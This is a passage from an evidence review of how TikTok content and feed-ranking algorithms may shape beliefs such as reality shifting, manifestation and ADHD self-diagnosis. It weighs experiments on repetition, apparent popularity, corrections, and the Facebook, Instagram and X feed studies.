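In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) tested claims more like those about reality shifting. An earlier study had found that repetition increased the perceived truth of trivia about four times as much as that of conspiracy theories, but the trivia was more plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio therefore paired each conspiracy theory with an equally plausible false trivia statement, such as the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land. Their 296 participants saw half of the statements once before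 rating the truth of all of them from 1 to 6. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia.

Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition makes conspiracy theories and trivia seem truer in similar ways. But the increase was nearly twice as large for trivia, and by their own calculation the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that repetition has a small effect on belief in conspiracy theories than that the effect is as large as it is for trivia. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking were more sceptical overall, but repetition affected them about as much as it did anyone else.

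### Apparent popularity

People can't check every claim themselves, so it often makes sense to consider how many others believe it. In *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, Orticio, Martí and Kidd (2022) ran two experiments on this, with 366 and 202 American adults. Participants read 30 statements about fringe beliefs, such as that the earth is flat or that masks harm their wearers. They estimated how likely each statement was to be true, from 0 to 100, and how many people in 100 believed it.

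They then went through the statements again, this time also seeing how many of ten survey respondents supposedly believed each one. For half of the statements, this number roughly matched the participant's own guess, and for the other half it was 40 percentage points higher. Someone who had guessed 19 in 100 would see either two in ten or six in ten.

The higher numbers raised belief by an average of 5.4 points in the first experiment and 6.6 in the second, compared with 0.5 and 1.2 for the matching numbers. In the second experiment, participants thought they were memorising the numbers for a quiz, so they were less likely to give answers they thought the researchers wanted. Belief rose most among people who had been unsure, and hardly at all among those who had been certain.

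Orticio and colleagues conclude that people treat popularity rationally, as one piece of evidence to weigh against what they already know. Their results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not calculate how much a perfectly rational person would have changed their beliefs, so the participants may have changed theirs too much or too little.

Someone could reason the same way on a feed and still go wrong, because the numbers there are a poor sample. If you hear that six in ten people agreed with a claim, you also know that four disagreed, but a view count doesn't show how many viewers disagreed.

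The University of Michigan's *Conspiracy content drives anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok, YouTube* describes a study of 206,350 comments on videos about finance, wellness and conspiracy theories. Most comments agreed with the video, even when its claims were controversial. But the researchers estimated that less than 1% of a typical For You feed expresses the distrust of institutions they were studying, so the commenters may also be very unlike TikTok users in general.

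Suppose a million people watch a shifting tutorial and only 5% of them believe it. If one believer in 100 leaves an approving comment and one sceptic in 10,000 leaves a critical one, the video will have 500 approving comments and 95 critical ones. A newcomer would see that 84% of the comments approve, although 95% of the audience didn't believe the video.

If a fifth of the videos in a user's feed are about shifting, she may conclude that a great many people shift, when the proportion mostly reflects what she has watched. Ten creators who learned the raven method from the same video also aren't independent witnesses. Orticio and colleagues cite research in which people gave less weight to a group's opinion when its members shared a source, but a TikTok viewer can rarely tell whether creators share one.

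Even an accurate count of believers would be weak evidence for reality shifting. The number of people who recommend a restaurant is informative because most of them have eaten there, but most respondents to the shifters' own questionnaires had never managed to shift.

### "If you're seeing this"

*In FYP We Trust* (Cotter, DeCook and colleagues, 2022) describes a TikTok video in which a woman tells viewers that they once asked her to bring them a reminder when they needed it, and that this is it. She tells them not to live in fear, because they are going through a transition and have dormant talents. Text on the screen says that she added no hashtags, caption or music. The top commenter, who had stopped working a month earlier and was worried about money, called the timing "immaculate".

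Cotter and colleagues use the term "algorithmic conspirituality" for cases where people feel a personal, often revelatory connection to a recommended video and explain it as a kind of cosmic intervention through the algorithm. The term adapts "conspirituality", the mixture of conspiracy theories and New Age spirituality in which nothing happens by accident.

A recommendation system can match a video without hashtags to viewers whose histories resemble those of people who finished it. Creators mention the missing hashtags to suggest that the software had no way to choose viewers, so something else must have delivered the video. The video may really have reached a viewer at a good time, but the system's ordinary matching may explain why.

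Vague wording also helps a claim feel true. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what they thought were their individual results from a personality test. They all received the same description, taken largely from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. One line said that they had a great deal of unused capacity, which is close to the video's claim about dormant talents. Psychologists call people's tendency to accept vague and mostly flattering descriptions as specific to them the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Forer tested only one class, and the students had good reason to trust their teacher. Viewers have less reason to trust a stranger on TikTok, but they can swipe past any description that doesn't fit, and few would stop to comment that it was wrong.

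Coincidence probably explains some of these experiences too. A user who watches 120 videos a day, as on the Chinese platform, sees 3,600 a month. If one in a thousand seemed uncannily relevant, she would see three or four of those a month and probably remember them better than the rest.

In Penn State's *Q&A*, Cotter and her colleague Ankolika De discuss their interviews with TikTok users, all of whom understood that the feed is a piece of technology. Most did not want to believe it was anything more, and one called the idea "goofy". But some had still found themselves seeing a higher power at work, usually when a recommendation fitted extraordinarily well, when they were emotional, or when they already held spiritual beliefs. The researchers call this "reflexive ambivalence", and Cotter compares these users to people who say they don't believe in horoscopes but still feel that one might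 be right.

Creators don't have to believe it either. The actress Natalie Morales used the line in a caption to encourage people to follow their dreams, and a sponsored post for a Sephora and Kohl's sweepstakes borrowed the format. Cotter and colleagues suspect that the format makes messages more persuasive because viewers who trust the algorithm also trust what it recommends. They did not test this, and they chose their three main examples from videos in their own feeds, so their paper doesn't show how common or effective the format is.

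### Excuses for failure

Suppose a girl tries the raven method for 30 nights and never leaves her bedroom. If the method worked one night in five for anyone who followed the instructions, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be about 1 in 800, and she should probably conclude that it doesn't work. But suppose she has learned that it works only for people without doubts, and that failing proves she had doubts. She would then expect 30 failures whether the method was real or not, so they wouldn't be evidence against it. Beliefs protected this way are sometimes called self-sealing.

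A self-sealing claim could still be true, because doubt does interfere with some abilities. A diver may fail because she is nervous, but we can see that she is nervous before she jumps, and we can watch calmer divers succeed. Shifters could run a similar test by writing down how much doubt they feel each evening, then checking whether people with less doubt shift more often. This test can't work if the only evidence of doubt is the failure itself.

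Many believers also count successes in the method's favour without counting failures against it, which is inconsistent. If shifting tonight would make the girl more confident in the method, failing to shift should make her at least slightly less confident. Otherwise she could be sure before trying it that no result would count against her belief.

The biased handling of evidence that Mele describes is a form of *motivated reasoning*. Kunda's caffeine drinkers did this without being told to, but blaming failure on doubt makes the bias part of the method. A committed shifter has a reason to avoid reading sceptical explanations or keeping an honest record of her failures, because either might create doubt. If she still fails, she may blame herself, as one of Millar's manifesters did.

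Predictions with dates are harder to protect from disproof, but psychologists have long used one to argue that failure can even strengthen belief. In 1954 an American named Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied the group from the inside. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, members became more committed and began looking for converts. The book attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members who had given up a great deal for the prophecy could reduce the discomfort by persuading other people that they had been right.

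*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that nearly the opposite happened. Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. According to Kelly's abstract, as quoted in the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, the researchers also fabricated psychic messages and covertly manipulated the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

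Kelly also points out, in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, that researchers who studied other failed prophecies generally did not find what the book describes. In 1962, for example, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a Pentecostal group that had predicted a disaster. When it didn't happen, the members kept their faith but did not start recruiting. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that not everyone thinks Kelly's findings overturn the older work entirely. There is plenty of other evidence for cognitive dissonance, and people do sometimes keep a belief after a prophecy fails. The preacher William Miller predicted that Jesus would return in 1844. When that didn't happen, many of Miller's followers gave up, but some decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven.

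If Kelly is right, Martin's group is a poor example of failure strengthening belief. It may even suggest that an obvious failure can end a belief fairly quickly, although researchers interfered so much that it is hard to know what the group would have done without them. Shifters seldom face such an obvious failure, because they set no date, make their attempts alone in bed, and can always try again the next day.

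### From the laboratory to the feed

The experiments on repetition and popularity give good evidence that both can raise belief slightly, but none of them involved scrolling through TikTok. The effect might be larger in a feed, because someone deciding whether to swipe is probably thinking more about interest than truth. Ye and colleagues found an average repetition effect of 0.42 when people first saw the statements while doing an unrelated task, but only 0.10 when they first had to judge whether each one was true. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports the same pattern for headlines. Participants who had first rated headlines for interest later found them more accurate than new ones, while those who had first rated them for truth did not.

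Other differences between the studies and a feed could make the effect weaker in a feed. When participants learned that a repeated statement was false or came from an unreliable source, it seemed less true to them, on average, than a new statement. Videos that mock shifting might likewise make claims about it seem less true to viewers. Most of the studies also repeated statements word for word, whereas a feed repeats an idea in many versions. However, the few studies that reworded statements did not find a smaller effect.

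Most studies tested people within a week, while a user may see videos about shifting for months. Lyons (2023) analysed three national US surveys that repeated real political headlines after about two weeks. Repetition had the strongest effect on people over 60, although the differences between age groups were small. Most of the shifters who answered the first Reddit questionnaire, however, were teenagers.

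Finding a claim more believable may also not change what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them 2.56 for accuracy on average, compared with 2.18 for people who saw them once. But the two groups were equally willing to get vaccinated. Trying to shift has much less serious consequences than refusing a vaccine, so a small change in belief might affect behaviour more there, but this is a guess.

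Orticio and colleagues told participants how many people held a belief, and they only infer that likes and views would have a similar effect. The inference has some support from a study they cite, in which people using a simulated feed shared more posts and checked fewer facts when the engagement figures were high.

The other two explanations have less evidence. The Barnum effect shows that people accept vague descriptions of themselves, but not that they then believe whatever else the speaker tells them. The argument about self-sealing beliefs shows that someone could fail every night without having a reason to give up, but not how many people think this way.

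These effects may also overlap on a real feed. A girl who sees ten tutorials in a week has seen the claim repeated and has a reason to think it is popular, so adding the laboratory effects could count some of the same influence twice.

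## Does watching it change what users believe?

Suppose a girl watches shifting tutorials on TikTok for a month and comes to believe that people can visit Hogwarts. The tutorials may well have convinced her. But the ranking is responsible only if it led her to watch tutorials she wouldn't have watched otherwise, and she might have searched for them anyway after a friend mentioned shifting at school. Roughly speaking:

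effect of the ranking = extra videos watched because of it × effect of each extra video

Either part could be close to zero. Researchers estimate the effect of videos by randomly choosing which ones people watch. To estimate the effect of a ranking system, they randomly assign people to different feeds and let them watch what they like.

### Twelve minutes of ADHD videos

In *Misinformation mayhem*, Schiros, Bowman and Antshel (2025) showed TikTok-style videos to 490 students at Syracuse University. None of the students had an ADHD diagnosis, but all reported at least two symptoms often, and their average symptom score was similar to that of young adults with a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each student to watch about 12 minutes of videos that made false claims about ADHD, gave accurate information about it, or discussed sleep. The same young presenter appeared in all the videos.

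The students took a 14-question true-or-false test before and after watching. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum total of 56.

| Videos watched | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about ADHD | 10.0 | 8.7 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Accurate information about ADHD | 10.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Sleep | 10.0 | 9.8 | 33.2 | 35.2 |

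Students who watched the false videos got more than one extra question wrong, yet they became almost as confident as those who watched the accurate ones. Schiros and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little overestimate what they know. A simpler explanation is that both groups had just watched a short lesson, and the students who got the false one couldn't easily tell it was false. They also rated the false videos as more expert and more entertaining than the other students rated the accurate ones.

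The false videos also made students slightly keener on treatment. Students who watched them reported stronger intentions than the sleep group, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, to seek both standard treatments, such as stimulant medication, and treatments with little evidence behind them, such as changes in diet. But overall intentions to seek treatment, which included more general questions, did not differ significantly between the groups. None of the treatment results differed significantly between the false and accurate videos either, so the effect may come from thinking about ADHD for 12 minutes rather than from the errors. Some of these students had enough symptoms that seeing a doctor would have been sensible anyway.

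Which videos the students watched accounted for about 8% of the variation in their knowledge afterwards and 19% of the variation in their confidence, but less than 3% of the variation in either kind of treatment intention. Schiros and colleagues point out that this was a single session and that repeated exposure might have a larger effect. But the study's design may also have made the effects larger than they would be on TikTok. The students answered the questions straight after watching, and they could not swipe past presenters they found annoying or videos they distrusted, as TikTok users can within seconds.

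This is good evidence that a short set of videos can teach people false things about a medical condition. It is weaker evidence about self-diagnosis, because believing that a symptom belongs to ADHD is different from believing that you have ADHD. It is weaker still about shifting, since most of the false claims in the videos would have sounded plausible to someone who had not studied the subject.

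### Do the videos change beliefs about oneself?

The 843 Canadian students in *A double-edged hashtag* reported their own ADHD status. In the preregistered part of the study, which the researchers had planned publicly in advance, students who watched more ADHD content on TikTok thought ADHD was more common. On average, students guessed that 34% of the population could get a diagnosis, while the researchers put the real figure for adults at about 3 to 7%. Frequent viewers also thought the average person, with or without ADHD, had more severe symptoms.

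These results are correlational. Watching the videos may have raised the students' estimates, or students who already thought ADHD was common may have found the videos more interesting. The researchers controlled for age, gender and whether each student had a diagnosis, but not for everything that might matter, such as having a sister with ADHD.

The study also included a before-and-after test. Students rated how confident they were, from 1 to 7, that they did or did not have ADHD. They then watched ten popular TikToks, five of which two psychologists had rated highly and five of which the psychologists had rated badly, and answered again. About half chose to watch one of the psychologists explain the ratings, and these students answered a third time:

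| Belief about themselves | Before | After ten TikToks | After the psychologist's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't have ADHD" | 5.15 | 4.77 | 5.06 |
| "I have ADHD" (self-diagnosed) | 4.49 | 4.60 | 4.62 |

The TikToks made students without ADHD less sure that they didn't have it, and the psychologist's video mostly reassured them. Self-diagnosed students became very slightly more confident that they had ADHD after the TikToks and did not change their minds after the psychologist's video. Students with a formal diagnosis stayed about as confident as before.

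Motivated reasoning may not explain why the self-diagnosed students accepted the support and ignored the criticism. The psychologist was criticising the videos, so someone who had diagnosed herself because she loses her keys every day had learned nothing new about her own symptoms. The changes were also small, the analysis was exploratory, and no comparison group watched unrelated videos. Some people might have changed their answers just because the researchers asked twice.

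### How far does a correction help?

TikTok users often post videos that play part of somebody else's video and then explain what is wrong with it. *How effective are TikTok misinformation debunking videos?* (Bhargava, MacDonald and colleagues, 2023) tested such videos with 1,169 Americans. Each participant was randomly assigned one of six false claims, for example that simple tests can tell whether someone is "left-brained" or "right-brained". Some watched only a video making the claim, some only a correction, and some the false video followed by the correction.

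All of them then watched two more videos on the subject, one true and one false, and rated their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7. Those who had seen both the false video and its correction agreed 0.34 points less than those who had seen only the false video. For people who had seen only the correction, the difference was 0.23 points. The effects were small (0.17 and 0.12 standard deviations), but they remained after people watched another false video a minute or two later.

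The correction did little to help people judge new videos. Participants who had seen the false video and its correction rated the next true video as slightly more credible, but they trusted the next false one about as much as other participants did. So a girl who watches a good explanation of why the raven method fails may become a bit more sceptical of it but still find the pillow method as convincing as before.

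This experiment lacked a comparison group that watched no videos, so we can't tell how much the false videos raised belief or how much of that increase the corrections reversed. Most of the claims were also unpleasant or neutral, such as the claim that an artificial sweetener causes cancer. People may resist corrections more when they want a claim to be true, as Kunda's caffeine drinkers did.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

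For several years, the largest experiments on whole feeds suggested that ranking had little effect on political attitudes. Academics ran these experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election. Meta could not block the results, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the academics had the final say on the analysis.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced some volunteers' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers had predicted this would reduce polarisation. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms each day, 37% more than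 the average monthly user, compared with 73% more for people who kept the ranked feed. But after three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Compared with the ranked feed, however, Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 69%. That increase was small as a share of the feed, from about 2.6% to 4.4%.

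Nyhan and colleagues tested a more direct change in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they left some feeds unchanged and, in others, lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups who shared the user's politics. This reduced like-minded posts from about 54% of the feed to 36%. It had no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

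When the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, users saw less than half as much political news and their knowledge of the news fell, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. A self-deceptive claim such as "the raven method works by moving your awareness" is more like a piece of information than a party loyalty, so a feed that introduces people to new claims might have more effect than the polarisation results suggest.

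### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) noticed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the Meta experiment had only taken the algorithm away from people who already had it. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off without X's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed the 4,965 who finished.

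About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the results separately for them and for people who had been using the algorithm:

| Opinion or behaviour | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
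| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions about policies and current news in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. Switching it off had almost no effect on these opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

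The algorithm showed people more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, 17.1% compared with 14.6%. It also showed more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the effects lasted because users started following some of the conservative activists they saw, and those accounts stay in their feeds when they switch the algorithm off. To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the experiment. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks on the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

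This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Switching on the algorithm increased the share of people following a conservative account by 3.7 percentage points but lowered the share who viewed Ukraine's president positively by 7.4 points. New follows therefore seem more likely to have maintained opinions than to have caused the whole change. The data on follows also cover only about half the participants.

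The two groups may also have been different kinds of people. The algorithm was X's default, so users on the chronological feed had deliberately switched to it. They were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who want control over their feed may also react differently to losing it, and adjusting for age and education would not account for that. These users had probably also seen the algorithmic feed before they turned it off, so we can't learn from them how it affects newcomers.

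In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi said that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. If so, X's feed worked much like Davidson and Ye's simulated feed, which changed opinions without anyone planning it. X has rebuilt its ranking system since 2023, so the political direction of the effect may be different now.

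### Half a video

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched for some participants, and two did for others.

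The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had hardly any effect on their opinions. In one of the three experiments, they made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some moderates by 0.05. Almost every other effect on opinion was indistinguishable from zero.

This is weaker evidence against rabbit holes than it looks, because the recommendations changed viewing only slightly. The slanted list raised the share of videos people watched from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person made at most four choices, so 12 points is about half a video about the minimum wage, which is probably too little to change many minds.

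In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, accounts that kept watching mental health videos got about 13 more of them per day, out of 40, than accounts that skipped them. The accounts behaved differently but had the same ranking system, so the comparison with this experiment isn't exact. Still, it suggests that the first part of the formula, the change in viewing, can be far larger on TikTok than it was here.

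The videos themselves had some effect. Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates to start with a liberal or a conservative video, and the starting video slightly moved their opinions, at least when slanted recommendations followed it. In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched fixed sequences of videos, as they might with autoplay. Moderates moved a little towards whichever side they watched, but sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same. For shifting, this suggests that whether a girl watches tutorials at all may matter more than whether the tutorials escalate from lucid dreaming to leaving this reality for good.

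### Why did some experiments find a change?

Differences in length do not explain these results very well. A session of 23 minutes may be too short to change a political opinion, but the Facebook and Instagram experiments lasted almost twice as long as the one on X and found less. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that changed people's feelings about political opponents in ten days by moving hostile political posts up or down the feed.

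The outcomes the researchers measured matter more. Neither party loyalty on X nor polarisation on Facebook changed. The opinions that did change were about recent events, such as the investigations into Trump. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions shift faster than political identities. But the choice of outcomes can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect on X, because everyone there answered the same questions.

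That leaves people's earlier exposure as the best explanation for why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. As the table shows, long-term users of the algorithm already had much the same opinions as people who had just switched to it, and they kept the accounts they had followed. The same could apply to Meta's experiment. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told Stars and Stripes (2023) that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by then, which would have filled a chronological feed with posts too. She also said Meta had already introduced aggressive election protections, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual.

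Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, gave three possible reasons why it found no change in attitudes: three months may be too short, people had already used the platforms for years, and they also get information elsewhere. The X results support the point about years of use but don't prove it, because Facebook and X differ in many other ways, including what their algorithms promote.

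Persistence would work differently on TikTok, where watch time seems to matter more than following, so a shifter's past viewing would probably do more to keep tutorials in her feed than the creators she follows. She may also have joined a shifting forum, which no change to TikTok would affect.

### Are beliefs about oneself easier to change than political views?

Most of the feed experiments concern American politics, where adults have heard the arguments for years and have friends who would notice if they changed sides. A fourteen-year-old may have no opinion about shifting when she sees her first tutorial on it. In experiments by Orticio and colleagues, apparent popularity swayed undecided people like her the most. Liu and colleagues also say opinions may be easier to change on issues less prominent than the ones they chose.

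Political claims also meet organised opposition. Someone who sees an advert for one party will soon see one for the other, but nobody runs a comparable campaign against shifting techniques such as the pillow method. Many shifters may get almost all their information on the subject from TikTok and a forum.

Desire could also matter. On X, the effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were presumably more willing to accept conservative messages, although the sample was too small to be sure. People who would love to visit Hogwarts, or who badly want an explanation for their troubles at school, might be similarly receptive.

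On the other hand, people have much more evidence about themselves than about the war in Ukraine. A girl who tries to shift knows that she woke up in her own bed. Her parents and teachers also know her, and may laugh if she says otherwise. People also have settled views of themselves, which can be as hard to change as party loyalty. In *A double-edged hashtag*, for example, students with a formal ADHD diagnosis barely reacted to ten videos about ADHD. It also takes much more to convince someone that she visited Hogwarts than to change her opinion about the minimum wage.

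Whether videos change a belief probably depends on how clearly experience can contradict it. Almost everyone sometimes loses concentration, so a student who looks for signs of ADHD will find some, and she can't tell from her memories whether she has it. Someone who looks for signs of being lucky will find them too. It's easier to tell whether you seem to have visited another world, although shifters' "symptoms" and "mini-shifts" make even that less clear. If this is right, videos should change beliefs about ADHD and luck more easily than beliefs about having shifted. They might still persuade a girl that other people can shift, which is enough to make her try.

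### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different TikTok feeds and then measured what they believed about themselves. Such an experiment would need at least three groups. The first would get the ordinary feed. The second would get the same feed with most videos about shifting, manifestation and self-diagnosis removed. The third would get a feed that includes such videos but does not rank by engagement. Comparing the second group with the first would show the effect of the videos, and comparing the third with the first would show the effect of the ranking.

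Researchers would ask everyone the same questions every month, such as whether they have ADHD, whether people can shift, and whether picturing a job helps someone get it. They would also record what each person watched, and keep asking the questions for some time after everyone returned to the ordinary feed.

Researchers can't ethically fill teenagers' feeds with false claims about their own minds, so an experiment would have to remove such videos instead. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content partly for a similar reason. But the X results suggest that removing content from people who have seen it for years may have no visible effect, even if the content changed them earlier. Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting people who are new to TikTok and reducing the videos for some of them from the first day.

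The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 2% of new users would come to believe in shifting if the videos were removed, and 3% would with the ordinary feed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group. Asking people to rate how likely shifting is to be real, from 0 to 100, might reduce the number somewhat. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people for 23-minute sessions, so an experiment lasting several months would probably need TikTok's cooperation.

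## What happens to people who take up these beliefs?

A girl whose feed convinces her that people can visit Hogwarts, or that the universe will send her money, might end up happier, end up worse off, or lose interest within a fortnight. Most studies of these outcomes compare people who hold a belief with people who don't, so they can't show that the belief caused any difference between the groups. A few experiments come closer to testing cause by randomly assigning people to imagine good things or to receive good news. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to take up manifestation or shifting.

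### Manifestation and money

Dixon, Hornsey and Hartley (2025), in *"The Secret" to Success?*, surveyed 1,023 people in three studies. They wrote a questionnaire called the Manifestation Scale, which has one group of statements about personal power, such as "I can speak success into existence through positive self-talk", and another about help from the universe or a higher power.

Over a third of the participants endorsed these beliefs, but the threshold was fairly low. In-Mind's *What is manifesting all about?* prints a short version of the questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 7, and counts anyone who averages above 4 as a believer. Someone who answered 5 to every question would count, even if she had never written an affirmation.

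People with higher scores thought they were more successful, had bigger ambitions and were more confident of achieving them. But Young reports that in the first study they had no higher incomes and no more education than anyone else. They may simply have felt better about similar lives, which would be a benefit. Dixon and colleagues also raise the possibility that manifesters who report success in a survey are just following the method, which teaches people to act as if they have already succeeded.

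In the third study, manifesters were more likely to own cryptocurrency, though no more likely to invest in the stock market. They were also more likely to believe in getting rich quickly and to have gone bankrupt. The researchers described an unlikely future in which the participant's best talent earned $300,000 a year, attracted more than 100,000 fans and improved thousands of lives. Manifesters were more inclined to think this could happen to them. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2023), Hartley said manifesters typically stayed optimistic even when their finances were poor, and she feared this could draw them into volatile investments.

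The bankruptcy finding gets the most attention, but it is weak evidence that believing in manifestation causes bankruptcy. Participants reported their current beliefs and their past bankruptcies, so for some the bankruptcy may have come first. Someone who has lost a business may turn to manifestation for hope. A taste for long shots could also lead someone to buy cryptocurrency, borrow too much and find manifestation appealing, without any of these causing the others.

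*Positive fortune telling enhances men's financial risk taking* provides some causal evidence about a similar belief. In its experiments, people received a positive, neutral or negative fortune, and the positive fortunes made men take more financial risks. Participants in one sample rated their belief in fortune telling at only 36 out of 100 on average, so most of them were not devoted believers. A tarot video that promises money might have a similar effect on a viewer who considers tarot silly. But the experiments tested how a single fortune affected choices in an experiment, so they don't show whether taking up a whole belief system leads to serious losses such as bankruptcy.

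Research on manifestation itself has not advanced much further. Guo, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Validating the Chinese Version of the Manifestation Scale (CVMS)*, tested a translated scale on 1,901 Chinese adults and found the same two groups of beliefs, so researchers can now study manifesters outside America. To learn how the belief affects people, they would need to survey people before they took it up and follow them for several years.

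### Does picturing success help?

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent decades studying what happens when people imagine getting what they want. She distinguishes positive expectations (judging that something is likely) from positive fantasies (daydreaming pleasantly about it). In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 women in a weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight than those who didn't, but women with rosier fantasies about being slim lost less.

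Oettingen and Doris Mayer found the same pattern in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future* (2002). University graduates who often had positive fantasies about getting a job sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less two years later. These are correlations too, and graduates may fantasize more because their job search is going badly.

Heather Kappes and Oettingen therefore ran experiments, reported in *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy* (2011). In one, some women imagined looking wonderful in high heels, while others imagined a more doubtful version. The first group had lower systolic blood pressure afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign that these women were less ready to exert themselves. Their explanation is that a fantasy lets people enjoy a success in advance, so they relax as if the work were already over.

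What people picture also matters. In *From Thought to Action* (1999), Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor had students do mental exercises for a few minutes a day before an exam. Picturing themselves studying led to better marks, but picturing a good grade did not. According to In-Mind, visualisation techniques in other areas of psychology also emphasise the person's own action.

Manifestation combines a positive expectation with a positive fantasy, so this research doesn't show simply that it helps or harms. A "lucky girl" who expects good things and therefore applies for more jobs may well get one, but a woman who pictures her rent as already paid has less reason to ask for an extra shift. Oettingen advises people to imagine the wish and then the main obstacle to it, which she calls mental contrasting, whereas followers of the law of assumption are taught to leave out the obstacle.

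Oettingen, Mayer and Sam Portnow reported in *Pleasure Now, Pain Later* (2016) that people with more positive fantasies had fewer symptoms of depression at the time but more of them later. The researchers didn't assign the fantasies, so a third factor could explain the link. But if the link is causal, a survey of how manifesters feel today would make the practice look better than it is.

### Are mild illusions healthy?

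In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people tend to think too well of themselves, overestimate how much they control and expect too much of the future. Taylor and Brown thought these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work hard. They also cited evidence that mildly depressed people see themselves more accurately. On this view, a lucky girl's beliefs are normal, and she differs from most contented people only in saying them aloud.

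C. Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?* (1994) that much of the evidence did not show which people were wrong about themselves. If most people call themselves above average, some must be mistaken, but many really are above average. To identify those with illusions, researchers need something to compare each person's self-description with.

Colvin, Block and David Funder made such a comparison in *Overly Positive Self-Evaluations and Personality* (1995), using the judgements of people who had observed the participants. Participants who flattered themselves tended to have poorer social skills and worse psychological adjustment. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer (2001) compared students' opinions of their academic ability with their records. Students who overrated themselves felt better at first, but their self-esteem and interest in their studies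 declined over the following years, and they got no better grades. The evidence for the claim about depression has also weakened. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev and colleagues tried to reproduce the best-known experiment behind it and did not find that depressed people were more accurate.

The dispute continues partly because the two sides measure different things. People who think well of themselves do tend to feel good, but it is much less clear whether they also do well or are liked by others. And Taylor and Brown were defending only mild illusions. Someone can think she drives slightly better than she does without ignoring bad news. Self-deceptive content goes further by telling people to discount the evidence that would otherwise keep an illusion mild.

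### What does shifting do for shifters?

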